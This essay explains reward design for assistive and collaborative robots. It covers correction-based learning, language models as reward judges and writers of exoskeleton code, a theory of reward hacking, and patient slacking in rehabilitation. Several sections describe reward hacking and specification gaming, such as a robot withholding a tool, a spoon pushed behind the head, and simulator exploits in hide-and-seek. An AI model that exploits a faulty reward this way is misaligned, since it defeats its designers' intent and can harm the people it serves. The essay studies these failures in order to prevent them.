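In a simplified case with two directions, suppose the woman pushes 10 newtons sideways and 2 newtons down. A downward push of 2 newtons alone would have lowered the arm by the same amount, so $\hat\beta=2/[2(104-4)]=0.01$. If she had pushed 2 newtons down and 0.5 newtons sideways, $\hat\beta$ would be 4.

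The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that the push concerned a criterion on its list, then changes the weights by roughly $p$ times the usual amount. A push with $p=0.05$ therefore has almost no lasting effect, although the arm still gives way while she is pushing.

To find out which values of $\hat\beta$ to expect, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a robot arm carrying a cup to try to correct the arm's height above the table, its distance from them or the cup's angle. The researchers then calculated $\hat\beta$ as if the robot knew about only some of these criteria. The values were significantly higher when the criteria it knew about included the one the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017).

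### What the user study found

The user study also had 12 participants, aged 18 to 30. The robot took a cup from the person and put it on the table, but either carried it too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's list included the relevant criterion in one task and omitted it in another. Everyone tried both the standard robot, which learned fully from every push, and the cautious one, without knowing how either worked.

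The researchers measured *regret*, the difference between the robot's path and the ideal path, summed over the criteria. When the criterion was missing, the cautious robot had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the criterion was on the list, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991), so there was no sign that caution had slowed useful learning. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, with the cautious robot (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

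That last result makes sense, because a cautious robot avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn the right one, so the woman in the example would have to push the arm away every time it came past. Her case also wasn't one of the four tasks, as the missing criteria in the user study were the cup's height and angle. The researchers also showed participants the path they were supposed to want, which makes their corrections more consistent than they would be at home.

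For assistive robots, I worry most about who supplied the reference pushes. The check treats an inefficient push as a sign that the person meant something else. Someone with a tremor or a weak arm may push inefficiently even when correcting a criterion on the list, and the robot would then learn least from the people it was built for. A designer should record reference pushes from the intended users, probably from each of them separately.

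### When the wrong explanation fits

The check can also fail when a missing criterion is correlated with a known one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using full demonstrations, in which people guided the arm along the whole path. They asked 12 people to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot's criteria included distance from a laptop on the table but not distance from people.

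Some participants chose paths that also stayed well clear of the laptop. Given one such path, the program inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. For paths that passed over the laptop, it correctly had low confidence in every explanation. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the program's confidence stayed low, though it was slightly higher for the laptop explanation than for the others.

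A single correction that fits the known criteria doesn't prove that the list of criteria is complete. Corrections in varied situations help more than repeated corrections in the same one. For example, if the designer moves the laptop to the other side of the table and the person still guides the cup around their own body, the laptop no longer explains the correction.

In another test, the criterion was on the list but its formula didn't match what people meant by it. Bobu and colleagues asked participants to keep the cup close to the table. The formula added up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the ideal movement dropped to the table at once and slid along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seems reasonable, but a single demonstration then looked like a poor attempt, and the program needed several to identify the criterion. A designer who gets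 low confidence should therefore check the formulas of the existing criteria as well as look for a new one.

### Finding the missing criterion

A designer can infer from low confidence that something is wrong, but not what. Bobu and colleagues say that a robot should ideally identify the missing criterion too, but warn that one correction is very little data for this because the person could have meant many things by it.

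After a push that fits no criterion on its list, the robot could ask the worker what was wrong. An answer such as "too close to my face" narrows the search far more than another push would. The designer still has to make that answer measurable, which here requires a sensor that can locate the worker's face and a formula for distance that rises and falls with the worker's discomfort. The robot should then replay the earlier pushes with the new criterion on the list. If $\hat\beta$ goes up for the pushes that made no sense before, the answer was probably right.

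Some people can't say what bothered them but may show it by rearranging things. A worker who keeps sliding a tray of parts out of the arm's way gives the designer good reason to add the tray to the reward, and one who moves their stool back before each handover may want more distance. These actions are ambiguous, since people also move trays to reach the parts, so I would use them to decide what to ask about, not to change the reward's weights directly.

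### Language models as judges and authors

Twenty comparisons are a lot to ask of a tired person, but a training program needs many more. One shortcut is to let a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text, stand in for the person. It could read descriptions of two simulated handovers and pick the better one, thousands of times over. It could also write the reward itself, as a formula or code.

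When a language model does the judging, collecting more of its answers doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the person. Suppose it picks the gentle handover 90% of the time, but this worker prefers the fast one. After a thousand answers, the learned reward will be very precise but won't fit this worker. Describing the worker to the model may not help much, just as knowing the wearers' height and weight wouldn't have helped in the ankle-exoskeleton study.

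Language models have better information to work from when they revise their work after a real trial. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five models from the GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families wrote control code for an elbow exoskeleton. They wrote policies rather than rewards, and the researchers fixed the goal of lowering muscle activity while the wearer completed the task. After each trial, the model received the muscle recordings and the wearer's comments, and could revise its code.

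The only wearer, a healthy 20-year-old man, did dumbbell curls, lifted a box and carried a 17.5 kg water bag. With the first versions from DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, he couldn't finish the curls because the device interfered when he lowered his arm. After one revision, he could complete all three tasks with every model. The abstract describes this as effective assistance from all four families, but he was "highly dissatisfied" with DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi on both the curls and the water bag.

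His comments are the most useful result for reward design. In the curls, the first version from one GPT model, 6-astra, cut his biceps activity by 33.0% and his triceps activity by 39.2% compared with no exoskeleton, but he found the help abrupt and too strong. The revised version cut biceps activity by 32.7% and triceps activity by 20.6%, and he was satisfied with it. A reward based only on muscle activity would have scored the first version higher.

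The revised code also responded poorly to unexpected changes. In a test where he dropped the water bag, the 6-astra policy kept assisting, and activity rose in all four recorded muscles. A separate program limited the torque to 9 newton-metres throughout and restricted how quickly it could change. Any code that a language model writes for a robot in contact with a person needs a limit like this that the model can't edit.

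With one wearer and so few trials, the study can't show which model is best, and it gives only indirect evidence about how well language models write rewards. It does suggest a sensible way to divide the work. A language model is well suited to proposing criteria at the start, and might suggest distance from the body before anyone has to push the arm away. It can also turn a comment such as "too abrupt" into a candidate term for the reward. The worker's own choices should then set the weights, with a few held back to check whether the finished reward predicts them.

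## How optimisation exploits a faulty reward

A reward learned from a worker's choices between handovers can correctly predict every choice the designer held back for checking and still produce a robot that never hands over the tool. The worker has judged only the handovers the robot showed them, while the optimiser searches through everything the robot can do. If any of those behaviours scores higher than a good handover, more training makes the robot more likely to find it.

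### The tool that never arrives

In a fourth behaviour, D, the robot picks up the tool, stops just out of the worker's reach and holds still. The worker isn't reaching for anything, so posture scores 1. Nothing moves near them, so calm also scores 1. Speed scores 0. With equal weights, D scores 0.67 overall, higher than the 0.63 for C, the best real handover.

A designer who compared only A, B and C would have no reason to suspect this. All three end with the tool in the worker's hand, so comparing them can't show how the reward scores a behaviour that ends with the tool somewhere else.

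Changing the weights doesn't help much. Suppose the designer keeps the weights for posture and calm equal and raises the weight for speed. D has the highest total until the weight for speed reaches about 0.41, and above that A does. The gentle handover, C, never has the highest total, although it did at all the lower weights before D was available. A designer who thought D won because the weight for speed was too low, and so raised it, would end up with A, the handover that frightens the worker.

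The cut-off at 0 is part of the fault. With a range of 3 to 13 seconds and no cut-off, a one-minute wait would score −4.7 for speed and bring D's total down to −0.9. But if a worker went to lunch for half an hour while the robot held the tool, the total would be about −59, enough to cancel more than 90 good handovers.

A better reward gives the robot its total only if the worker is holding the tool within 13 seconds, and 0 otherwise. D then scores 0, and A, B and C keep their totals.

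A bonus for completion also works if it is large enough. A bonus of 0.1 raises C to 0.73, above D. But it raises A only to 0.63 and B to 0.62, both still below D, so if a shelf blocks C, the robot goes back to withholding the tool. Since the totals run from 0 to 1, any bonus above 1 ensures that every completed handover scores higher than every uncompleted one.

The designer still has to measure completion. If the program checks only that the gripper has opened, dropping the tool on the floor counts as completion. A wrist sensor can check that the worker was bearing the tool's weight before the gripper let go.

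### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that fits D. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Here $\pi$ is D and $\pi'$ is C. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and a change that raises the proxy can never make the true result worse.

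Whether a reward is hackable depends on which policies the robot can use. Suppose the worker ranks the real handovers C, A, B, as the equal-weight sum does. If only those three are available, the sum is unhackable. Adding D makes it hackable, even though the worker's preferences and the formula stay the same.

Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the uncounted kitchen can never outweigh a counted room. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In this example, omitting rooms is therefore safe only if together they matter no more than any single room the proxy still counts.

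The paper's main theorem shows that this rarely works for a learning robot. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the available policies include at least one policy and every small variation in its action probabilities. Under those conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

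A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose the proxy and the worker agree that a gentle handover is best and a dropped tool is worst, but disagree slightly about B:

1. The worker considers B exactly as good as a robot that hands over gently 70% of the time and drops the tool 30% of the time.
2. The proxy puts B level with a robot that hands over gently only 40% of the time.
3. Take a robot that hands over gently 55% of the time. The worker prefers B to this robot, but the proxy scores this robot above B.

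Such a reversal is impossible only if the two percentages match for B and for every other behaviour, in which case the two rewards produce the same ranking. This version of the result assumes a robot that picks one behaviour at random and sticks with it. Skalse and colleagues also prove the result for policies that choose afresh in each state.

The theorem still applies under most restrictions on a robot. Keeping only the policies whose proxy score is close to the best doesn't help, because that set still contains small variations. A force limit doesn't help either, since the robot can usually still vary its speed, path and timing a little.

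A short menu of fixed behaviours is different, because Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has some useful unhackable proxy besides an exact copy of the true ranking, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The robot that handed people a mug had 12 combinations of settings, so such a proxy exists for it, but the designers' own proxy may not have been one. They could check by comparing its ranking with a person's on all 66 pairs of combinations, if the person were willing to judge that many.

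The theorem doesn't imply that a robot will exploit its reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if training would never reach either of them, or if the person would barely notice the difference between them. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five.

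### Criteria left out or given the wrong weight

Simulated people provide a close parallel to D. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained over 500 policies, most of them to control a virtual arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a screen. The reward had three terms:

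$$r=w_{\text{bonus}}\,f_{\text{bonus}}-w_{\text{distance}}\,f_{\text{distance}}-w_{\text{effort}}\,f_{\text{effort}}$$

The bonus was for pressing the correct button, and the other two terms penalised distance from it and muscular effort.

When distance was the only term in the reward, the arm moved to the correct button but touched it from the side without pressing it, and its success rate was below 25%. It still scored well because the distance was low. The reward was *missing a criterion* because it didn't measure completion. In a typing task, an arm trained the same way sometimes tried to press the keys from below. Adding the completion bonus fixed the problem in both tasks.

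A reward can also include every relevant criterion but weight them wrongly against each other. Selder and colleagues tried four effort formulas in the button task, with a weight of 8 on the bonus and 1 on distance. For three of the formulas, effort weights above 10 made the arm fail completely or press only the button nearest its starting position. Each press still earned the bonus, but the penalty for the effort of reaching the other buttons was presumably larger.

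Stillness can also have a different cause. When the reward combined the effort penalty and the bonus but left out distance, the arm didn't move at all. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) first reported this, and raising the bonus from 1 to 50 made no difference. Early random movements probably incurred the effort penalty and almost never pressed the right button, so the arm learned to stop moving before it could discover the bonus. With the bonus alone, the arm pressed one button most of the time and made erratic movements towards the other three. Pressing all four would have scored higher, so this was a failure to learn the task rather than reward hacking.

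A designer can tell these problems apart by using the reward to score both the behaviour they wanted and the behaviour the robot learned. If the wanted behaviour scores higher, the reward may be fine and the training needs work. If it scores lower, as C does against D, the reward is at fault.

### A spoon behind the head

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports this comparison on two tasks from *Assistive Gym*, feeding and itch scratching, without human participants. The researchers started with a robot that already did each task well and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, which gave them 324 attempts of varying quality. They used the simulator's own reward to compare the attempts in all 52,326 possible pairs, then trained a neural network to learn a new reward from the results.

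The learned reward was nearly always higher for the better member of a pair from new attempts. The researchers then trained robots on this reward and compared them with robots trained on the simulator's reward.

| | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices on fresh pairs | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Task success, learned reward | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Task success, simulator's reward | 99.0% | 97.0% |

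The training itself had worked. In the feeding task, the robot that often failed averaged 277 points under the learned reward, while the robot that nearly always succeeded averaged only 124.

The cause was a bad proxy for distance. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward forward movement of the spoon instead of closeness to the mouth. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth in effect scored −10, a spoon at the mouth 0, and a spoon 10 cm past it +10. In front of the face, this score ranks spoon positions in the same order as true distance. Because the score kept rising beyond that region, the optimiser pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

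In the scratching task, the learned reward favoured certain movements of two of the arm's joints, so the robot kept the tool near the itch and turned the last section of its arm in circles. Increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. Scratching improved greatly only when the researchers gave the network a yes-or-no input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

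Another test removed all information about the food from the learned reward's inputs. The robot trained on this reward still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food and succeeded 4% of the time. A second robot, which also could not sense the food but was trained on the simulator's reward, succeeded 99% of the time. The first robot therefore failed because its reward lacked information about the food, not because it could not sense the food itself.

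These results limit what a designer can conclude from testing a reward on held-back choices. The held-back pairs came from the same mixture of skilled and random behaviour as the training pairs, so hardly any of them showed a spoon behind someone's head. The robot reached those positions only after training on the reward. The researchers tried one penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour, but performance got worse.

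The simulated hand from 2017 could appear to grasp an object because its human judges saw it from only one viewpoint. A designer who judges dressing from one camera could be misled in the same way, because a sleeve can look fully on from the front while bunched behind the elbow.

### Points that keep adding up

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, wanted to find out how a mobile factory robot might hit someone. They worked in simulation and trained the person rather than the robot. The simulated worker chose a walking speed and turning rate every moment, and earned a reward for danger. A collision was worth 100 to 200 points. Otherwise, while the robot was moving, each time step earned

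$$e^{-d}$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. If $d$ is in metres, standing half a metre away earns 0.61 per step, so 165 such steps are worth as much as the mildest collision.

The robot had a laser scanner that stopped it whenever someone came too close. The worker learned to use this:

1. They walked in front of the robot, collecting points as they got closer.
2. The scanner stopped the robot, which also stopped the points.
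3. They stepped out of the scanner's field, and the robot started again.
4. They repeated this until the 30-second limit.

The reward was summed over time, so the worker could keep raising it indefinitely without causing the collision the researchers were looking for. Huck and colleagues first ended any run in which the worker lingered in the scanner's field, which only reduced the problem. They then scored only the most dangerous moment of each run. The worker stopped stepping in and out, and average computing time fell by 19% to 61%. Learning with the new score produced more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 test configurations, up from 19 with the old score.

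Scoring the peak suits a search for collisions better than it suits posture, where repetition matters.

Suppose a robot helping someone dress earns 1 point for each centimetre the sleeve moves up the arm and loses nothing when it slips back. Pulling the sleeve 50 cm up the arm earns 50 points, but sliding it 10 cm up and down eight times earns 80. Deducting a point for each centimetre the sleeve slips back fixes this, because the total then depends only on where the sleeve ends up.

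The same fault occurs in games. *AI Finds A Way*, an August 2026 collection of 26 surprising results in machine learning, describes programs that learned to fight in the strategy game StarCraft II. They earned points for damaging enemy shields, which regrow, so instead of destroying the enemy they let the shields recover and damaged them again.

### Faults in the simulator

Sometimes the fault is in the simulated world rather than the reward. *AI Finds A Way* describes two teams playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The playground had no edges at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it indefinitely. After the researchers enclosed the playground, the hiders found they could force a ramp through the boundary by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the software let players propel themselves without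 touching the ground.

In another case, a program practised the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The program found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing. The researchers warned that such a strategy would fail in the real game, usually because it leads to situations that the network models badly.

A robot that trains with a simulated patient faces the same problem. If the simulator sometimes lets cloth pass through an elbow, the robot can finish quickly and score well by pulling the sleeve straight through the joint, but the same pull would hurt a real person. Smaller simulation errors also matter, and may partly explain why most of the board-lifting policies that Martins and colleagues trained entered the forbidden elbow angles on the real robot.

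### Recognising the cause

Each of these five causes leaves a different trace in the training records or in a video of the robot.

| Cause | Example | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | The tool held out of reach, the button touched but not pressed | The score rises while the share of completed tasks stays low |
| Wrong exchange rate | The arm that presses only the nearest button | One term is close to its best value and another close to its worst |
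| Bad proxy | The spoon behind the head, the hand in front of the object | A second measurement of the same thing disagrees with the first |
| Sum over time | The worker stepping in and out of the scanner's field | The robot repeats a movement until time runs out |
| Simulator error | The ramp pushed through a wall | The movement is physically impossible, or works in only one simulator |

A designer can see most of these signs only by recording each reward term separately and watching the robot, because the total looks good in every row. Sometimes the change is sudden. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept rising. A robot that behaved well halfway through training therefore needs checking again at the end.

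The categories overlap. D involves a missing criterion, but it also scores 0 on one term and 1 on two others, which looks like a wrong exchange rate. Comparing what would remain after each repair helps distinguish the two. Raising the weight on speed gets rid of D but leaves the worker with A, whereas requiring completion does not change the choice among real handovers.

### How much of this happens with real people?

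In the cases described here, the feeding robot, the grasping hand, the factory robot, the muscular arm and any people they might have touched were all simulated. The nearest evidence from real contact comes from the mug handovers, where attention and reaction time were misleading measures of comfort for two of the twelve volunteers. That robot chose among 12 ordinary ways to pass a mug, so even its worst choice was mild.

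It's hard to estimate from this how common the problem is in physical assistance. *AI Finds A Way* collects striking stories and doesn't count the projects in which nothing went wrong. But Selder and colleagues observe that researchers rarely report the rewards that failed along the way, which biases the evidence in the other direction. A team that caught its dressing robot sliding a sleeve back and forth would probably correct the reward and publish only the version that worked.

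Tuning on a person probably gives an optimiser fewer chances to exploit a faulty reward than training in simulation does. An exoskeleton wearer tries perhaps a hundred settings, all within a range that the designer chose, and can object to any of them. The feeding policies trained for a million steps with nobody watching. If a policy learns an exploit in simulation, it keeps that exploit when someone installs it on a real robot arm.

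Most of these failures can reasonably be seen as ordinary design bugs. Designers used a signed distance where they needed an absolute one, added up a quantity they should have capped, or forgot to require that the task be finished. Most of the repairs were short and simple. Selder and colleagues also found that a reward can work across a wide range of weights. Without an effort term, every bonus weight they tested from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success on the button task, although the largest took about twice as long to train as a weight of 8. Skalse and colleagues say that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice with some care, even though their theorem might suggest the opposite.

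I think this view is right about the causes but understates how hard they are to find. Most bugs in a robot's software do harm only when somebody triggers them by chance, but an optimiser tries millions of actions and repeats whatever scores well. Fixing one bug can also lead the optimiser to exploit another, as the hide-and-seek researchers found. *AI Finds A Way* recommends that designers keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive experiments. For a robot that dresses people, this is another reason to keep the force limit outside the reward.

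## Harm that comes through the way people adapt to the robot

Even a reward that no optimiser can exploit may lead to harm later, because the person changes in response to the robot. Stroke patients learn how much of a movement the robot will do for them, and workers settle into the posture and pace it offers. A reward that scores each movement separately doesn't measure these changes.

### Why patients stop trying

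A rehabilitation robot rewarded for keeping a patient's hand close to a moving target can score perfectly by moving the patient's arm for them, but the patient then gets little practice. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* uses the term "slacking hypothesis" for the concern that a robot could reduce recovery by encouraging people to put in less effort or attention. Researchers think effort is essential for the changes in the nervous system that restore movement. People also learn partly by correcting their errors, so a robot that prevents every error removes that opportunity to learn.

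People reduce their effort when a robot helps them. The review cites an experiment in which people with incomplete spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking in a stiff robot than walking with therapists' help.

Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, studied slacking with an air-powered arm exoskeleton. They made the exoskeleton soft so that patients could still make errors and feel in control, but softness alone would let a weak arm sag. At the robot's effective stiffness of 109 newtons per metre, an arm that needs 40 newtons of lift would hang 37 cm below its target.

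The controller therefore learns how much force the patient fails to supply at each of 120 points in the space around them. For one point and the vertical direction only, the rule simplifies to

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=k\,e-\frac{F}{\tau}$$

where $F$ is the lifting force the robot has learned, $e$ is how far the hand is below the target, $k$ sets how fast the robot learns from errors, and $\tau$ sets how slowly its help decays. The full equation, in Wolbrecht, Chan and Le (2007), in *Real-Time Computer Modeling of Weakness Following Stroke Optimizes Robotic Assistance*, also responds to errors in speed. It limits the decay mostly to points near the hand, so the robot keeps what it has learned elsewhere.

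Without the decay term $F/\tau$, the robot gradually takes over:

1. The robot lifts until the hand is on target. The error is now zero, so $F$ stays constant.
2. The patient relaxes a little and the hand drops.
3. The robot increases $F$ until the hand is back on target.
4. $F$ stays at the new level, because only a hand above the target would lower it.

Each time the patient relaxes, the robot ends up carrying more. With the decay term and $\tau=10$ seconds, as in the experiments, the robot's assistance $F$ falls by about a tenth every second while the error is zero, so the patient has to lift more or let the hand sink.

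The help levels off at $F=k\tau e$. For illustration, suppose the arm weighs 25 newtons and $k$ is 2 newtons per second for each centimetre of error. If we ignore the robot's soft spring, a limp arm hangs 1.25 cm low while the robot carries all 25 newtons. If the patient lifts 15 newtons, the robot carries the other 10 and the arm hangs only 0.5 cm low.

### What happened with stroke patients

Eleven people took part in the 2008 experiments, all at least six months after a stroke. They followed a cursor back and forth 20 times between two points 30 cm apart. Without the decay term, the robot ended up supporting nearly all of the arm's weight, even for people with mild impairments. Adding the term significantly reduced the robot's help, and the amount of help then depended on how impaired the person was.

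Tracking was slightly worse with the decay term, although the average error stayed under 2 cm. A reward based only on tracking error would therefore have favoured the version without the term, which let patients slack.

In another condition, the patients kept their arms limp for the first five movements and then started trying. The robot first learned to carry the whole arm. Once the patients joined in, it reduced its help if the decay term was on, but kept lifting almost as hard if the term was off.

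The decay term doesn't force anyone to make an effort. Wolbrecht and colleagues asked pilot participants to stay passive, raised the decay rate until the robot could no longer bring the arm into the target, and then used the highest rate that still worked. A patient who does nothing still reaches the target, with the hand a little low, so the method works only if the patient cares about that last centimetre. A faster decay would demand more effort, but the weakest patients might then fail to reach the target.

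These experiments measured effort but did not measure recovery. The 2007 paper also describes a pilot in which a 46-year-old woman trained with the robot for an hour three times a week, eleven years after her stroke. Wolbrecht and colleagues report that her movement improved significantly over eight weeks. Nobody trained without the decay term for comparison, so it is unclear whether the decay term caused the improvement. The 2008 paper proposes a better test, in which two groups practise the same movements with different decay rates.

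### How quickly the robot has to withdraw

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived the decay from a cost function. For each step a person takes on a treadmill, the robot minimises

$$J=\tfrac12\,(x-x_f)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}R^2$$

where $x$ is the height of the step, $x_f$ the desired height, $R$ the robot's helping force, and $\lambda$ the weight on that force. The second term makes the robot's own help count against it. In simulation, a robot with too small a $\lambda$ never reduced its help, and one with too large a $\lambda$ allowed big errors.

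The researchers combined this cost with a model of how people learn. When a person makes no error, they keep only a fraction $f_H$ of their muscular effort from one step to the next, because the body also tries to save effort. The best robot keeps a fraction

$$f_R=\frac{f_H}{1+\lambda K^2}$$

of its help, where $K$ is the stiffness of the leg. Any positive $\lambda$ makes $f_R$ smaller than $f_H$, so the robot has to withdraw its help faster than the person reduces their effort.

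With the published averages ($f_H=0.76$ and $K=3$ newtons per centimetre) and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, $f_R$ is 0.40. After three perfect steps, the person would still make 44% of the original effort, while the robot would give only 6% of its original help.

The researchers tested this on ten healthy adults. To stand in for an injury, a robot pushed one leg upward during each swing with a force that peaked at about 6% of body weight, or roughly 41 newtons for someone who weighs 70 kg. The robot could also help by cancelling part of the push. This help made the first errors significantly smaller and faded as people learned, but it never faded completely because the robot kept responding to the ordinary variation in their steps. When the researchers made the robot largely ignore errors within the normal range (about 4 cm either way for an average participant), the help fell to zero for all ten people,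 apart from brief increases after unusually bad steps.

Four of the ten then walked with a robot that withdrew too slowly, keeping 90% of its help from one step to the next. It ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the upward push for the four people. When the researchers switched off the forces without warning, these people showed much less of the low stepping that normally follows learning to resist an upward push. They had learned less because the robot had cancelled most or all of the push for them.

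This experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The robot's formula includes a term for the size of the push, which was available because the robot itself produced the push. A therapy robot has no such direct information about a patient's impairment. By the published formula and averages, the push term adds help worth about 13% of the push at every step. A robot that keeps 40% of its help from one step to the next builds up help worth only about a fifth of the push this way, but one that keeps 90% builds up help worth more than the whole push, even without responding to any errors.

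The right rate also varies between people. The standard deviation of $f_H$ was 0.21, so a robot that keeps 90% may withdraw fast enough for some people. Others may need one that withdraws faster than the average suggests. Emken and colleagues also point out that limiting errors can slow learning. When errors are safe and not too discouraging, it may be better for a robot to amplify them.

### Do patients recover better?

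The clinical evidence in the review goes up to 2009 and is much weaker than the evidence that people slack. In one comparison, stroke patients improved more with a robot that adjusted its help to their performance than earlier patients had with a robot that didn't. The two groups trained at different times, so something else may have changed. One trial found no significant difference between arm training with and without robotic help, and another found none between helping a movement and resisting it.

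In two trials of walking after stroke, patients improved substantially more in walking speed and one-legged balance with help from therapists than with help from a robot. Slacking by patients the robot helped could explain this, but therapists differ from robots in many other ways, such as noticing when someone is discouraged.

In one study, people who practised hand movements with more robotic help gained more than people who had less help and did the rest of their exercises unaided. Help may keep people practising. The review quotes a stroke patient who asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?"

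None of these trials compared the same robot with and without decaying help, so they don't establish that the decay term improves recovery. Designers still have good reason to penalize the robot's force, because otherwise the reward doesn't favor leaving any work to the patient. But the clinician should choose the weight on that penalty and check what the patient can do with the robot switched off. The robot's force could fall because the patient is getting stronger, or only because the patient has started to compensate by leaning with the trunk.

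### One good posture, four hundred times

Repetition causes a similar problem at the workbench. If one position for the 3 kg tool has the best ergonomic score, a robot that maximises the score will offer the tool there every time. Each reach is easy, but the same muscles do the same work all day, and repetitive movement is itself a major risk factor for disorders of the neck, shoulders and arms.

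Researchers in Boston tested whether varying the handover position helps. Sixteen people aged 20 to 34 took 6.8 kg packages from a robot arm and carried them about 4 metres. Each person did 39 handovers with each of two robots, taking about eight minutes per robot. One robot chose positions that kept the person's weight centred over their feet. The other chose randomly among positions that briefly shifted the person's weight past the edge of the area around their feet.

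With the varied positions, people twisted further (their maximum twist averaged 69 degrees, compared with 64) and moved less smoothly. Their REBA posture scores were still significantly better, by 0.26 points, and they spent about 5% less of the trial in high-risk postures. Nine of the sixteen participants said they felt more alert with the varied robot. Participants differed on workload, frustration and which robot they preferred, and some found the varied robot too unpredictable.

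The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that variety is better than always using the best-scoring posture. The steady robot kept people balanced rather than minimising their REBA scores, so a robot that minimised them might have done better than both. Eight minutes is far too short to show an effect on injuries, and twisting further with a heavy package could itself be harmful.

Longer-term evidence is also hard to interpret. Researchers who followed butchers for six months found that experienced butchers varied their cutting movements more than beginners did. This variation may have protected them, or butchers who moved too uniformly may have left the job. Beginners who developed neck and shoulder pain also began to vary their movements more, so variation can be a sign of pain.

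If a designer wants variety, adding up the posture scores over a shift won't produce it. Suppose the worker takes the tool 400 times, the best position scores 3, and three others score 4. Always using the best position gives a total of 1,200, while using all four equally gives 1,500, which is worse. The designer can add a penalty that grows with the square of the number of uses:

$$\text{cost}=\sum_j\left(n_j s_j+w\,n_j^2\right)$$

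where $n_j$ is how often the robot uses position $j$, $s_j$ is that position's posture score, and $w$ is the weight on repetition. With $w=0.005$, the single position costs 2,000 and the equal split costs 1,700.

The robot has to remember its earlier handovers to calculate this. It should also choose only among positions that are individually safe, and show the worker the next position in advance. The formula doesn't account for order, so a hundred handovers in a row at each position score the same as switching every time. To give particular muscles time to rest, a designer would have to include the time since each position was last used.

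### When the robot sets the pace

A worker who takes a tool from the robot every 72 seconds takes 400 in an eight-hour shift, or 480 if the interval drops to 60 seconds. The average posture score per handover may be the same at both rates, so a reward based on that average doesn't count the extra 80 reaches.

The worker may also speed up without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose the robot averages the time between recent handovers and offers the next tool one second sooner, to avoid wasting time. The worker hurries to avoid keeping it waiting, the average falls by a second, and the robot moves its next offer forward again. After twelve rounds, a 72-second interval has shrunk to 60 seconds. Each adjustment is small, and the robot can't distinguish a worker who is comfortable at the new pace from one who is struggling to keep up. A simple safeguard is to let the worker start each handover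 or set a minimum interval between handovers.

National injury figures are little help in judging whether a robot's pace injures people during handovers. Robots have reduced work injuries in US and German manufacturing, but they can do this simply by taking over dangerous tasks. In a handover, the worker still reaches and lifts, perhaps faster than before. Figures for a whole industry combine both kinds of work. To measure the effect of pace, researchers would need the number of handovers, hours worked and injuries for the same workers, and a comparison group that controls its own pace.

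### Preferences that change with practice

People new to ankle exoskeletons came to prefer a stronger push with practice, so a reward fitted on the first day may reflect the preferences of someone still learning to use the device.

Even within one session, the order in which a wearer tries the settings can affect their answers. The healthy adults in the treadmill experiment needed tens of steps to adapt to the push on their leg, and their steps stayed altered for a while after it stopped. Emken and colleagues had them walk 100 steps without the push before starting a new condition. If a wearer compares two exoskeleton settings without a break like this, they judge the second while their gait is still adapted to the first.

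When a wearer's answers are collected over several weeks, the designer has to decide how much the older ones should count. Suppose a wearer makes 20 comparisons on the first day and five more at the end of each week. After four weeks, half of all the answers date from the first day. If the weight of each answer halves every week, the first-day answers make up only about 12% of the total weight. But the result is also less precise, because the 40 answers then have a total weight of only about 11, and a few careless choices can change it. The designer could reduce the weights more slowly for someone whose choices have been stable.

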